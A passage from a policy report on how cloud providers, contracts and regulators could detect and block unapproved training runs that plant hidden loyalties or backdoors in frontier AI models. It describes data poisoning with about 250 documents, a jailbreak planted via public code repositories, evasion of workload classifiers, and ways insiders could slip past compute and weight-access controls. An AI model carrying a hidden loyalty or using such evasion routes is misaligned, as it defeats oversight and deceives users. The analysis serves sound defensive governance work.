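Providers promise not to look at customers' data without permission, except when they must do so to keep the cluster healthy or comply with the law. This hides the training objective, which is part of the customer's code and settings. The weights are also customer data, so a provider may know how many terabytes a lab is storing without knowing what model they contain.

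### Compute accounting

Compute accounting estimates how much computation a customer has used. The simplest version needs only billing records:

computation = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × time × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of 10^26 operations, the size at which Executive Order 14110 required a report, would occupy around 60,000 H100 chips for 90 days at 34% utilisation. The provider usually has to assume a utilisation figure. If it assumes 34% and the lab achieves 50%, its estimate of the run's operations is about a third too low. Assuming 100% gives an upper limit, but that limit is nearly three times too high if the lab achieves 34%.

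Measurements can narrow this range. Chips have built-in counters that record how many instructions they execute, and the provider can also measure traffic to memory and between machines. Power use is a rougher guide because it does not rise in proportion to computation.

Even a provider that knows exactly how much compute an account used can't tell from that total what the customer used it for. The same cluster over the same month could have trained one large model or several small ones, or served an existing model to the public. The total is therefore only an upper limit on the compute used by any single run on that account.

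A lab can also split a run between providers, and each will see only part of it. Heim and colleagues think this would be difficult at the frontier. Each new generation of models has needed roughly ten times the computation of the one before, so if the threshold were just above today's models, a lab would need more than ten providers to keep each share of a next-generation run below it. The argument is weaker for a run only slightly over the threshold, because two providers would be enough. To catch split runs, Heim and colleagues want providers to monitor the rate of computation as well as the total, and to share information, although sharing it may raise problems under competition law.

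### Workload classification

Workload classification estimates what kind of job is running. A large pre-training run keeps tens of thousands of chips steadily busy, with regular traffic patterns between machines and little traffic to the internet. Training and inference (running a finished model) both begin with a forward pass, in which the model computes its output, but only training follows it with a backward pass (backpropagation) and an update to the weights. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass.

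Early results were promising, but the tests were easy. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that distinguished ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy on a public dataset of more than 3,000 jobs. They caution that researchers in this field mostly ran the jobs themselves on a few kinds of hardware. They also warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high when a false alarm means reporting a customer to a regulator.

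*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports a newer test that covers more hardware and includes deliberately disguised training. The researchers recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip, reading nine standard counters once a second. These counters, which include power, temperature and memory use, reveal nothing about the code or data. The classifier distinguished training from other workloads with 98.2% accuracy. It wrongly flagged 3.06% of the non-training cases, so a provider that checked 1,000 genuine inference jobs could expect about 31 false alarms.

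Disguising training lowered the detection rate. When Rahman and Tajdari tested the classifier on concealment methods absent from its training data, accuracy averaged 92.2%, and against the hardest method it detected only 43% of cases. Training spread over several chips was easier to detect than training on one. But the largest machine in the experiment had eight chips, so the results are only indirect evidence about clusters of tens of thousands of chips.

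*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the difference between training and inference may stop being a reliable boundary for regulation as fine-tuning becomes more powerful and models do more of their work at inference. Reinforcement learning already mixes the two, because the model generates answers between updates.

A provider that detects training at a frontier lab learns very little about whether the lab is following training-integrity rules, because the lab is supposed to train models. Fine-tuning uses the same operations in the same order whether the conversations are approved or written to plant a secret loyalty. Classifying a workload as training does help if the lab has reserved some machines for serving finished models, because any training on those machines breaks the rule.

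### How the customer can narrow or widen the view

In an ordinary cloud service, the provider runs software called a hypervisor beneath the customer's own system. The customer cannot alter the hypervisor, so the provider can read the chips' counters without trusting the customer. Under a bare-metal lease, the customer rents the physical machine and controls all the software on it. The provider still controls the network and knows how many machines it has leased and for how long. But counter readings come through the customer's software, which the customer could change to report invented values or replay old ones.

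Measuring the electricity supply avoids this problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 930 five-second samples from 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy on models not used to train it. The weight update was especially easy to recognise because it draws less power than the other steps. Installing such probes requires access to the building, which a provider already has but an outside auditor would need to get. The experiment covered only one chip, and nobody has yet shown that the method works on other hardware or a full cluster.

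Encryption hides the contents of a job more thoroughly. If the lab encrypts its files with keys only it holds, the provider cannot read them, though it still knows how much data there is and when it moves. An ordinary program has to decrypt the data before using it, so someone who controls the hypervisor could still copy it from memory. Confidential computing prevents this, and Heim and colleagues note that Nvidia's H100 and recent server processors from AMD and Intel support it. A provider that rents out confidential machines can still measure their power consumption and network traffic, but it gives up the technical ability to read what they are processing.

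The same hardware can show the provider more if the lab agrees, because an attested program can report selected facts about the job. Heim and colleagues suggest that a customer could prove that it did or did not train on a particular dataset, or that it ran a particular safety test, without showing the provider anything else. They caution that these techniques are not yet proven in commercial use. The lab's leaders could stop the reports unless the provider made attestation a condition of service.

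### Three rules put to the test

**No training run may exceed a stated size without approval.** A provider can check most of this rule on its own. If the leased chips could not reach the stated size before the lease ends, the lab cannot break the rule using only that provider's chips. If they could, the provider can ask for the approval before handing over the chips. Heim and colleagues propose a similar check for runs that a lab must report to the government. The approval should come directly from whoever is entitled to grant it, because a lab's leaders could forward a false one.

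The provider may still have to decide whether a busy cluster is doing one large run or several small ones. Network traffic helps, because machines training the same model exchange data constantly, which machines training separate models rarely need to do. It is harder to catch a lab that stops a run just below the limit and later continues from the last checkpoint as if starting a new job. The provider sees two permitted runs and cannot tell that the second continued the first.

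**Only signed code may train.** A provider cannot check this on its own, because it does not inspect code. With the lab's agreement, it could run the scheduling software itself and refuse any program without a valid signature. Under a bare-metal lease, the lab launches its own jobs, so the provider would need attestation from the chips instead.

In both cases the check covers only the program as it was when it started. A signed program that accepts further instructions from an unsigned file can do things its reviewers never approved. A rule requiring signatures can't prevent this unless reviewers refuse to sign programs that accept such files.

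**No unapproved data in post-training.** The provider's ordinary measurements are almost useless for enforcing this rule. In the backdoor experiments mentioned earlier, about 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor. At a thousand words each, they would total roughly 1.5 megabytes. A single checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model takes up about two terabytes at two bytes per parameter, over a million times as much. Metering network traffic or storage would not pick out the documents, and they would hardly change the length of the run.

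Attestation could make the rule checkable. An approved training program would hash each dataset and refuse to train if the hash was not on a list of approved hashes. The provider would receive proof that this program was running, without seeing the data. This works only if the signed-code rule is enforced first, because the program does the checking. For reinforcement learning, the list would also have to cover the tasks and the scoring system.

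### Refusing, throttling and suspending

A provider has the firmest control over the account as a whole. Heim and colleagues consider it highly feasible to revoke a customer's access, because providers already do so and control the hardware physically and through management software. They consider it impossible at present to act against one model without looking at the customer's code or data.

They also list milder measures. A provider could refuse capacity until the lab produces an approval, slow the lab's access during an investigation, reduce the number of chips, stop the suspect job, impose a fine, or report the matter to the authorities.

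Refusal takes little effort and works well for large runs, because a lab has to arrange for tens of thousands of chips in advance. It is less useful once the lab has leased a cluster for months, because the lab then divides the capacity among its jobs as it likes. Unless the provider operates the scheduler, it receives no request to refuse.

Throttling puts pressure on a lab in the middle of a long run. If the provider halves the capacity, a three-month run takes about six months. A six-hour fine-tuning job would take twelve hours, a delay that would hardly deter a lab. If the provider cannot tell which job broke the rule, it has to slow the approved work too.

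Suspending the account stops everything, including the services the lab's customers use. The provider loses income from what may be one of its largest clients, and might have to pay compensation if it was wrong. It could justify suspension for an enormous unapproved training run but hardly for a missing signature on one dataset. A provider that can only cut off everything will therefore seldom act on a minor breach, and the lab's leaders will know it. Suspension may also come too late, because the lab can copy a finished checkpoint to another provider.

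A severe penalty also makes the provider more reluctant to trust its own detectors. Rahman and Tajdari point out that the operator of a classifier can choose how certain it must be before raising an alarm. They expect a regulator looking for secret training to accept more false alarms, and a provider to demand more certainty to avoid flagging legitimate customers. Demanding more certainty means missing more real violations. Heim and colleagues recommend that a provider follow up doubtful cases by asking the customer for an explanation, as banks do with suspicious payments, but a lab's explanation may come from the executives who ordered the violation.

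Smaller penalties would be easier to impose. If every training job needed its own short-lived permission, the lab would lose only that job when a check failed. The lab could also keep training and public services in separate accounts, so the provider could suspend training without taking any product offline. An executive might then try to hide a training job in the public services account. Workload classification would be more useful in that account than in the training account, because any training found there would be a violation.

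## Calculation and experiment: post-training runs too small for compute oversight

A fine-tuning job that breaks a training-integrity rule might occupy a few chips for a few hours. The main laws on advanced AI apply to models whose training used more than a set number of arithmetic operations, and a job that small hardly changes the total.

### Compute thresholds in law

The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning the company that puts it on the European market. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set 10^23 training operations as the usual lower limit for such a model. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations matches the most advanced models and therefore poses systemic risk. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement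 on them.

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) sets a threshold of 10^26 operations. *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a New York State Senate bill to rewrite the state's RAISE Act, uses the same figure.

| Law | Threshold | Main duties | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23 operations (indicative) | Technical documentation, copyright policy, public summary of training content | In application since August 2025 |
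| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 operations | Notice to the Commission within two weeks, model evaluations, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | In application since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, changes by another company | A third of the original model's training compute (indicative) | The company becomes the provider of the modified model | In application since August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Public report on each new or substantially modified model, incident reports within 15 days. Developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
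| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Much the same, with incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission can enforce the European duties with fines from 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives 1 January 2026 as the start date of California's law. New York's governor signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The state's Department of Financial Services will write the detailed rules and enforce them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

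All three laws count post-training towards the total. California and New York explicitly include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The European Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after pre-training starts as part of the same model's life, and applies the one-third test only to other companies. A frontier lab's model is usually over the threshold before anyone fine-tunes it, and the lab's duties continue afterwards. But those duties concern the model as a whole, and none of these laws requires a lab to get outside approval for a particular training job or to tell anyone that the job took place.

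The Californian duties that come closest depend heavily on the lab's own judgement. A lab must publish a new report when it releases a "substantially modified" model, but its safety framework describes how it decides what counts as substantial. Unauthorised modification of a frontier model's weights is a reportable incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a lab that discovered a planted loyalty before it hurt anyone would not have to report it under that clause.

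California legislators considered a separate threshold for fine-tuning in SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill would have covered fine-tuning runs of at least 3 × 10^25 operations, millions of times more than a small job needs.

### The cost of a small run

For a standard language model that uses all of its weights on every token, a common approximation for training compute is:

operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

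Training uses about six floating-point operations per parameter per token, two in the forward pass (one multiplication and one addition) and four in the backward pass. The European Commission's guidelines also multiply six by the number of parameters and the number of training tokens, which gives about 7.5 × 10^22 operations for a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens.

Fine-tuning a model with 70 billion parameters on 10 million tokens, or roughly seven or eight million words, therefore takes about 4.2 × 10^18 operations. This is about 24 million times less than 10^26 and 2.4 million times less than 10^25. A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, about 40% of an H100's peak speed, would finish in just under three hours. However, the model would not fit on one H100, because its weights alone take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each and the chip has 80 gigabytes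 of memory. Eight chips, each running at that speed and using a memory-saving training method, would need about 22 minutes.

Training a trillion-parameter model on the same 10 million tokens would take 6 × 10^19 operations, still less than a millionth of the American thresholds. Another company that fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter model would need about 8 trillion tokens to reach a third of 10^25 operations, the limit that the Commission applies when a company modifying a systemic-risk model cannot find out how much compute went into the original.

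The permitted error and rounding would also hide the small job. The Commission accepts estimates of training compute that are within 30% of the reported figure, and asks for only two significant figures, as in 2.3 × 10^25. One unit in the last digit is 10^24 operations, or about 240,000 jobs of this size.

Lowering the threshold to 4 × 10^18 operations would not solve the problem, because the limit would then apply to anyone who used one modern chip for an afternoon and to nearly everything run within a frontier lab. At the speed assumed above, a cluster of 100,000 chips could run more than 800,000 jobs of that size in a day.

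The European total also leaves out some work that matters for a secret loyalty. Providers must count the compute they use to generate private synthetic data, including samples they later discard. They need not count the training of a reward model, which scores answers in reinforcement learning, or of a parent model, whose outputs teach another model. Someone could plant the loyalty in either model, and the compute used to do so would not appear in the reported figure.

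### The odds of finding it by inspection

If a run uses a fraction *f* of the lab's chips and leaves evidence on every chip it uses, *s* random inspections find it with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)^*s*.

With 300 inspections in a cluster of 100,000 chips, inspectors are almost certain to detect a run on 10,000 chips. The chance of missing it is about 2 in 100 trillion. For a run on eight chips, the chance of detection is about 2.4%, and raising it to 90% would require checking about 25,000 different chips, a quarter of the cluster. With 300 inspections, the chance of detection reaches 90% only for runs on roughly 770 chips or more.

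These figures are best cases, because under Shavit's proposed snapshot scheme a chip holds evidence only if its firmware happened to save a snapshot during the run. His full equation allows for this. At his example rate of one snapshot per chip every ten days on average, about 95% of the chips in a 30-day run would save at least one, so the correction is small. The small fine-tuning job uses less than three chip-hours in total, so the chance that any of its chips would save a snapshot is about 1.2%. The chance that a chip would save a snapshot and that 300 random inspections would then find that chip is about 1 in 27,000. Even if the plot took 1,000 such jobs, inspectors would have less than a 4% chance of catching at least one.

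In Shavit's results, inspection quickly becomes impractical as runs shrink. If an owner has 100,000 H100 chips, a 90% chance of catching a run as large as the one that trained GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, requires about 24,300 inspections a year. That run was some 75,000 times larger than the fine-tuning job. More frequent snapshots would help, but each one can hold up all the chips working on the same model.

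### How much data it takes to change a model

Small runs matter only if they can do harm, and there is good evidence that small amounts of data can. In the Anthropic research, 250 malicious documents were enough to poison models of every size tested, from 600 million parameters upwards. Banerjee and Aarne take this to suggest that the number needed may not grow with model size. They also cite a study of 24 models in which larger models picked up harmful behaviour from small amounts of poisoned data faster than smaller ones. They describe a real-world case in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, working alone and without access to DeepSeek's systems, placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. Users could then get past the model's safety guardrails.

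This evidence mostly concerns narrow behaviour, such as a response to a trigger. The 250 documents were a tiny part of much larger training runs, so the result shows how little data an attacker needs to add but doesn't show how small a separate run can be. Lamerton and Roger planted loyalties by fine-tuning, but these took effect only under specific conditions.

No one knows whether a sophisticated loyalty could be instilled with so little compute. A model with such a loyalty would have to recognise opportunities that its trainers never listed, hide its purpose from evaluators, and stay loyal through later rounds of training. Instilling this might take long reinforcement learning and many failed attempts. But a model that already plans well and understands its situation may need only a little more training to apply those skills for someone else.

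### When post-training is large

Post-training as a whole now takes substantial compute. xAI said in July 2025 that it had run Grok 4's reinforcement learning at the scale of pre-training. Reinforcement learning can take this much compute because the model has to write many long answers. Suppose a lab gives a 70-billion-parameter model a million problems, with 16 attempts at each and 10,000 tokens per attempt. Writing the answers takes about two operations per parameter per token, and training on them takes another six. The total is about 9 × 10^22 operations, over 20,000 times as many as the small fine-tuning job. At the speed assumed above, this would occupy 1,000 chips for two and a half days, and longer in practice because chips generate text less efficiently than they train.

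A compute provider could notice a job like this, even though it is about 1,100 times below the American thresholds. If a sophisticated loyalty required even more compute, say 1% of 10^26 operations, the run would occupy 1,000 chips for about 29 days, and 300 inspections using Shavit's snapshots would have roughly a 94% chance of finding it. Compute oversight would therefore be much more useful if loyalties turned out to require a lot of compute.

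But an executive may be able to tamper with an approved run instead of starting a separate one. The lab already has an approved reinforcement learning run that occupies thousands of chips. Changing its scoring system or replacing a few of its tasks adds almost no computation, so the provider would see the run it expected, at the expected size. Large-scale reinforcement learning makes this tampering harder to notice, although it makes a separate unapproved run on the same scale easier to notice.

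### Controlling access to the weights

An alternative to measuring computation is to control access to the weights. Fine-tuning a frontier model requires loading one of its checkpoints, however short the job. A lab could therefore require prior approval and a log entry for every job that loads a frontier checkpoint.

The log avoids the sampling problem only if software checks every entry. If a lab's systems loaded checkpoints 10,000 times a day and an auditor read 300 of the log entries, the auditor would have a 3% chance of seeing any given entry. Software can instead match each load to an approval and report every load that has none.

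The lab would first need an inventory of all its frontier checkpoints, including backups, intermediate versions and fine-tuned variants. It would then have to encrypt them and ensure that the decryption key reaches only approved jobs, so lab leadership must not be able to order the keyholders to release it. Approval would also have to cover the job's code and data. Otherwise an executive could get permission for a routine fine-tuning job and change the dataset afterwards.

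Labs load checkpoints not only to train them but also to answer customers, test for dangerous capabilities and study how the model works. Requiring several people to approve every load would halt this work, so a practical system would give standing permission for common uses and restrict what each can do. For example, a machine that serves customers could have permission to run the model but not to save altered weights. Reinforcement learning repeatedly sends updated weights to the machines that generate answers, so one approval would have to cover all the machines in the run, with controls on anything that leaves the group.

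The control must also cover files that change a model without replacing it. One common form of fine-tuning keeps the original weights fixed and trains a much smaller set of additional weights, called an adapter. Software combines the two when it runs the model. An unapproved adapter could give the model a new loyalty while the hash of the original checkpoint still matched, so the serving software must refuse any adapter that has not been separately approved.

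Some labs already offer customers part of this arrangement by letting them fine-tune a model through an online service. The customer uploads data, the lab's software runs the training, and the customer uses the result without receiving the weights. A lab could require its own researchers and executives to do most fine-tuning the same way. This rule would be harder to apply to staff who develop new training methods, because they need to change the training program itself.

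The American laws offer some support. Both California and New York require large developers to publish a framework that describes how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer "by internal or external parties". Neither law specifies who can authorise a modification, so a framework could leave this to the chief executive. But a lab must follow its published framework and must not make materially false statements about its compliance. If the lab promised in its framework that no job could load a frontier checkpoint without independent approval, and an executive secretly suspended that control, the lab would be breaking the law. The lab could still remove the promise openly if it published the new framework and its reasons within 30 days.

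Banerjee and Aarne want teams from the US intelligence agencies to test labs' infrastructure by attacking it. The test would be more informative here if the attackers had a chief executive's authority as well as a hacker's skills. They could then ask for an emergency exemption or tell the keyholders that a customer was waiting.

### Where copies defeat the control

The control has no effect on copies of the weights kept outside it. Shavit notes that once a model exists, people can copy its weights undetectably and run it on consumer graphics chips. Some copies may be older than the control. An engineer might have saved a checkpoint for an experiment a year earlier, or a partner might host the model in its own data centre. The lab's leaders could also make a copy just before the control begins and leave it out of the inventory.

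New copies are easier to prevent. A connection of 100 gigabits a second can transfer a trillion-parameter model's two-terabyte checkpoint in under three minutes. If the data centre's network allowed only 50 gigabytes a day to leave without special approval, the transfer would take 40 days. Metering outgoing traffic therefore has a good chance of detecting the transfer of a whole model. A smaller or compressed model would take less time to transfer. The limit also wouldn't stop someone from carrying out a storage drive, which is easier to arrange in a building the lab owns.

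A copy altered elsewhere can affect the lab's products only if someone brings it back to the lab. Comparing hashes at deployment could stop it then, but would not prevent executives from using the altered model privately on other computers. They would need only enough chips to run it, and a provider renting them those chips would have no reason to think the weights came from a frontier lab.

An executive could also avoid using the lab's checkpoints. Several companies publish the weights of capable models, which anyone can download and fine-tune. Someone with ordinary access to the lab's best model could collect its answers and train a published model to imitate them. The imitation would probably be less capable than the lab's model, and training it would take more computation than a small fine-tuning job. But the only trace at the lab would be a large number of ordinary questions.

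## Legal analysis: who can instruct a cloud provider to enforce a lab's policy

A provider that could detect and stop an unapproved training job would still need a reason to refuse its customer. That customer is the lab, which acts through people, normally its officers. Suppose the lab's chief technology officer tells the provider to reject any training job that the safety committee has not signed. Six months later, the chief executive tells the provider to drop the policy. Both instructions come from the same customer, so the later one replaces the earlier. If the provider kept blocking jobs, it might be breaking its contract to supply computing power.

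The policy binds the chief executive only if the provider has a duty to enforce it that the chief executive cannot cancel. Such a duty could come from six sources.

| Source of the instruction | Who may enforce it | Who may waive it | How fast it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board resolution sent to the provider | The board, in the lab's name | The board, by another resolution | As soon as the provider reads and accepts it |
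| Three-party contract | The outside party that signed it | The outside party | Minutes to days, depending on the contract |
| Lender's or shareholder's right | The lender or shareholder, usually against the lab only | The same lender or shareholder | Weeks or months if it has to sue |
| Regulator's order | The regulator, with legal penalties | The regulator or a later government | Quickly under an existing rule, but a new rule may take years |
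| Court order | Whoever obtained it, with the court's help | The court, or the claimant by dropping the case | Days at best |
| Provider's terms of service | The provider | The provider | Within a day if the provider wishes |

### Boards, shareholders and lenders

A board of directors ranks above the chief executive and can limit what the chief executive may tell a supplier. Banks already require signature cards and directors' resolutions before they let someone act for a corporate customer, according to a 2006 American Bar Association task force report reproduced in Grodner's *Security Interests in Deposit Accounts and Investment Property*. A lab's board could likewise send its provider a resolution under which only the safety committee may relax the training policy. In US law, a supplier can generally rely on an officer who appears to have authority, but not once it knows that the officer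 lacks it, so an email from the chief executive would no longer be enough to relax the policy.

However, the board can reverse the resolution as easily as it passed it. The chief executive usually sits on the board, may have chosen some of its members, and controls much of the information it receives. A resolution could also be forged or irregular. The company secretary normally certifies resolutions and often reports to management, so the original resolution should require the independent directors to sign any change themselves. If the provider ignores the resolution, the legal claim belongs to the lab, and the lab's officers would normally decide whether to pursue it.

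Shareholders elect directors and can sometimes sue on the company's behalf, but they cannot give orders to its suppliers. An investor could make the lab promise not to change its training policy without the investor's consent. A loan agreement could treat a change as a default and let the lender demand early repayment. But these terms bind only the lab. Unless the provider has signed too, it can do what the lab's officers ask and leave the investor or lender to sue the lab. Investors and lenders also want a financial return, so they may waive their rights if dropping the policy would make the lab more profitable.

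### How a lender controls a borrower's bank account

Lenders face a similar problem when a business offers its bank account as security for a loan. The business is still the bank's customer and could empty the account just before it defaults. Under Article 9 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law in force in every US state, lenders can solve this with a deposit account control agreement. The borrower, the lender and the bank sign it, and the bank promises to follow the lender's instructions about the money without asking the borrower again.

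The task force drafted a standard form, which works as follows:

1. The borrower uses the account as usual until the lender objects.
2. To object, the lender sends a notice to a designated person or department at the bank, with a copy of the signed agreement.
3. The bank has two business days to act, starting on the next business day if the notice arrives in the afternoon. It may act sooner without becoming liable to the borrower.
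4. The bank blocks the borrower's access to the money, even if this makes the borrower's cheques bounce.
5. The lender proves that its representative has authority to act and tells the bank where to send the money.

The bank does not have to decide whether the borrower has defaulted. The task force left the definition of default out of the form because it belongs in the loan contract between borrower and lender. A bank may still ask for evidence. The official commentary in the Maine Legislature's *An Act to Adopt the Model Revised Article 9 Secured Transactions* gives the example of a certificate stating that the borrower is in default. But the lender does not have legal control if the bank's duty depends on the borrower's further consent. New York's wording since 3 June 2026, which FindLaw reproduces, allows any condition except the borrower's further consent.

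The agreement's main advantage is that the lender can act without a court order. According to commentary published by the Maine Legislature, a lender without control risks losing the money before a court order can freeze the account.

Banks accept these agreements only on terms that protect them. Under the standard form, a bank is liable only for losses that its gross negligence or wilful misconduct directly caused. Some task force members objected that a bank could break the agreement and owe nothing. The banks saw the arrangement as a favour to their customers that exposed the banks to claims from strangers. According to Grodner, lenders and banks had each insisted on their own forms before the task force met, and the arguments sometimes delayed loans. A cloud provider would probably bargain the same way.

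### An equivalent clause for training jobs

In a training control agreement, an outside monitor would take the lender's place. The central clause might read:

> The Provider will run a training job on the Covered Accounts only if the Monitor has approved that job or its class of jobs. The Provider will follow the Monitor's instructions to stop a job, block new jobs or preserve job logs, without further consent from the Lab. No amendment, termination or removal of an account takes effect without the Monitor's signature. The Provider is not liable to the Lab for following the Monitor's instructions in good faith.

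The clause requires approval before a job starts, whereas a borrower can normally use an account until the lender objects. A later objection would be useless against small jobs, because the eight-chip fine-tuning job described earlier takes about 22 minutes. A lab could run it 130 times in the two days the standard form gives a bank to react. Lenders sometimes need the stricter arrangement too. The task force notes that when a lender relies mainly on the cash in an account, the borrower has no access to the account from the outset.

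If the lab's chief executive orders the provider to ignore the monitor, the clause still requires the provider to follow the monitor's instructions. The provider has promised the monitor that it will act without the lab's consent, and it isn't liable to the lab for keeping that promise. Board approval when the lab signs the agreement would make it harder for later executives to claim that nobody had authority to sign.

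The covered accounts must include every account that the lab or its affiliates hold with the provider, so that executives can't hide a training job in the account for public services. An account opened through a friendly company would still not be covered.

A plausible emergency is harder to handle. The lab may discover a dangerous flaw overnight and want to retrain the model at once. If the monitor takes two days to answer, the lab's staff will reasonably demand an exemption, which executives can later abuse. The monitor therefore needs people on call, or a narrow class of emergency jobs that it has approved in advance. Grodner's materials describe a more ordinary version of this problem, in which a lender's notice doesn't bind the bank until a designated recipient gets it. Task force members worried about what would happen if that person had died or left.

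The monitor also needs to stop one training job without closing the lab's whole cloud account. Most banks told the task force that they couldn't efficiently block and unblock an account repeatedly, so under the form a lender needs the bank's consent to withdraw a notice blocking the account. A training monitor that could only block the whole account, and couldn't easily unblock it, would seldom use that power.

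The agreement is weakest if the lab decides to leave the provider. A court would be unlikely to force a company to keep renting computers it no longer wants, whatever the agreement says about termination. Lenders have a better remedy because the loan contract can make closing the account a default, after which the borrower has to repay the loan. The monitor has lent nothing, so it lacks this remedy, but it could have some leverage if it held part of the key that decrypts the lab's checkpoints. A long notice period, with a duty to announce the departure publicly, would at least prevent the lab from leaving secretly.

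Executives could also try to replace the monitor. If the lab can dismiss it, a more accommodating successor could approve every job and sign any amendment. Someone other than the lab, such as an independent foundation, should therefore choose the successor.

Finally, the provider might break its promise. Damages for breach of contract normally compensate for financial loss, and the monitor loses no money when a lab trains an unapproved model. The agreement could name a sum that the provider must pay for each unapproved job, but US courts won't enforce a sum that is merely a penalty, and it would be difficult to estimate the likely harm from a secret loyalty. The monitor would do better with an explicit right to ask a court to make the provider comply. The agreement would also have to leave out a liability limit like the banks', because under that limit a provider that carelessly let a job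 through would owe nothing.

Article 9 also gives the lender a legal claim on the money, usually ahead of other creditors. A training monitor would have only its contract, which might not survive the lab's bankruptcy.

### Terms of service and past cut-offs

A provider can enforce its own terms without an outside party. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), an article in a Harvard law journal, summarises two large providers' rules for customers. Amazon forbids using its cloud for illegal or fraudulent activity or to encourage violence or other serious harm, and reserves the right to investigate. Google's policy also bans illegal activity, along with violating other people's legal rights and distributing viruses. These terms do not require customers to follow their own internal policies. A model's secret loyalty might count as fraud if the lab sold the model as impartial, but the provider would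 first have to learn about it.

A provider could add a term that requires labs to follow their published training rules. It could also remove that term, or decide not to enforce it against a valuable customer.

Providers have occasionally cut off customers at short notice. On 10 January 2021, four days after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon suspended the social network Parler over posts that encouraged violence. It had given Parler about a day's warning. Parler sued the next day, but on 21 January a federal judge declined to order Amazon to restore the service. Parler was offline until mid-February, when it returned with a different host.

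In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit in Israel's Ministry of Defence. Seven weeks earlier, the *Guardian* and its partners had reported that the Israeli military intelligence agency Unit 8200 was keeping recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft said it had examined its own business records and had not looked at the customer's content. According to the *Guardian*, the unit had already moved the data out of Microsoft's data centre.

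These cases show that a provider can act quickly and that a court may allow it, but they are weaker evidence that a provider would police a lab's training. Parler's posts were public, and journalists exposed the Israeli project, whereas an executive who planted a secret loyalty in a model would leave little for outsiders to find. Amazon and Microsoft also chose to act under heavy public pressure. Parler was a far smaller customer than a frontier lab, so Amazon risked much less income by suspending it.

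### Regulators and courts

A regulator can impose duties that the lab and provider cannot waive. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, recently did so for foreign data centres that serve customers from China and other restricted countries. The Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) reports that the bureau announced the interim rule on 16 November and that it took effect when published three days later.

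Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows that the centre will give companies from these countries more than a set amount of computing power. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of total processing performance, the department's measure of chip speed. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. The rule also covers chips already installed. A data centre operator must get a licence before it begins renting them out for a restricted use. Operators already providing such services have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get one.

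Some of these provisions would be useful in a rule on training. The bureau can tell an individual company in writing that particular items need a licence, which is much faster than issuing a new regulation. If a data centre can't or won't provide enough information about its customers, the supplier has to resolve the doubt before it ships anything. A training rule could similarly make a missing approval a reason to withhold computing power.

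Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that the rule also applies when someone uses remote access to train models that then go to restricted companies. Computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, is exempt if the supplier reports it. Suppliers and data centres therefore need to know something about the purpose of the work as well as who the customer is.

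However, the rule does not require anyone to enforce an American lab's training policy, and its legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers over cloud computing. The Act had not become law by 18 November. Nvidia supports legislation that would give the rule explicit authority, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. If the bureau's power over Chinese customers is in doubt, export law is a very poor basis for making a provider check an American lab's datasets, and Congress would probably have to pass a new law to require those checks.

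Governments can also repeal their own regulations. The same rule formally rescinded the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, an earlier licensing scheme for chip exports, which the department had stopped enforcing in 2025. A lab's leaders cannot waive a regulation, but they can lobby for its repeal.

A court order binds the provider whatever the lab's officers say, but someone must have the right to seek one. A monitor could sue under its agreement. A member of the public who suspected a secret loyalty usually could not, and a prosecutor would need evidence of a crime. The court in the Parler case took ten days to rule on an urgent request, which is quick for litigation but far too slow for a short training job. A provider can also resist an order. In 2016, as Lu recounts, a judge ordered Apple to help the FBI get past the security on a gunman's iPhone. Apple challenged the order, and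 the FBI got into the phone by other means before the courts settled the dispute.

### Constitutional limits on compulsory monitoring

A US law that required providers to monitor training would also have to comply with the Constitution. Lu argues that the government could probably compel providers to report usage figures but would find it much harder to make them hand over encrypted content or write decryption tools. Courts have not yet ruled on compute monitoring, so Lu bases this prediction on cases about phones, email and child abuse images.

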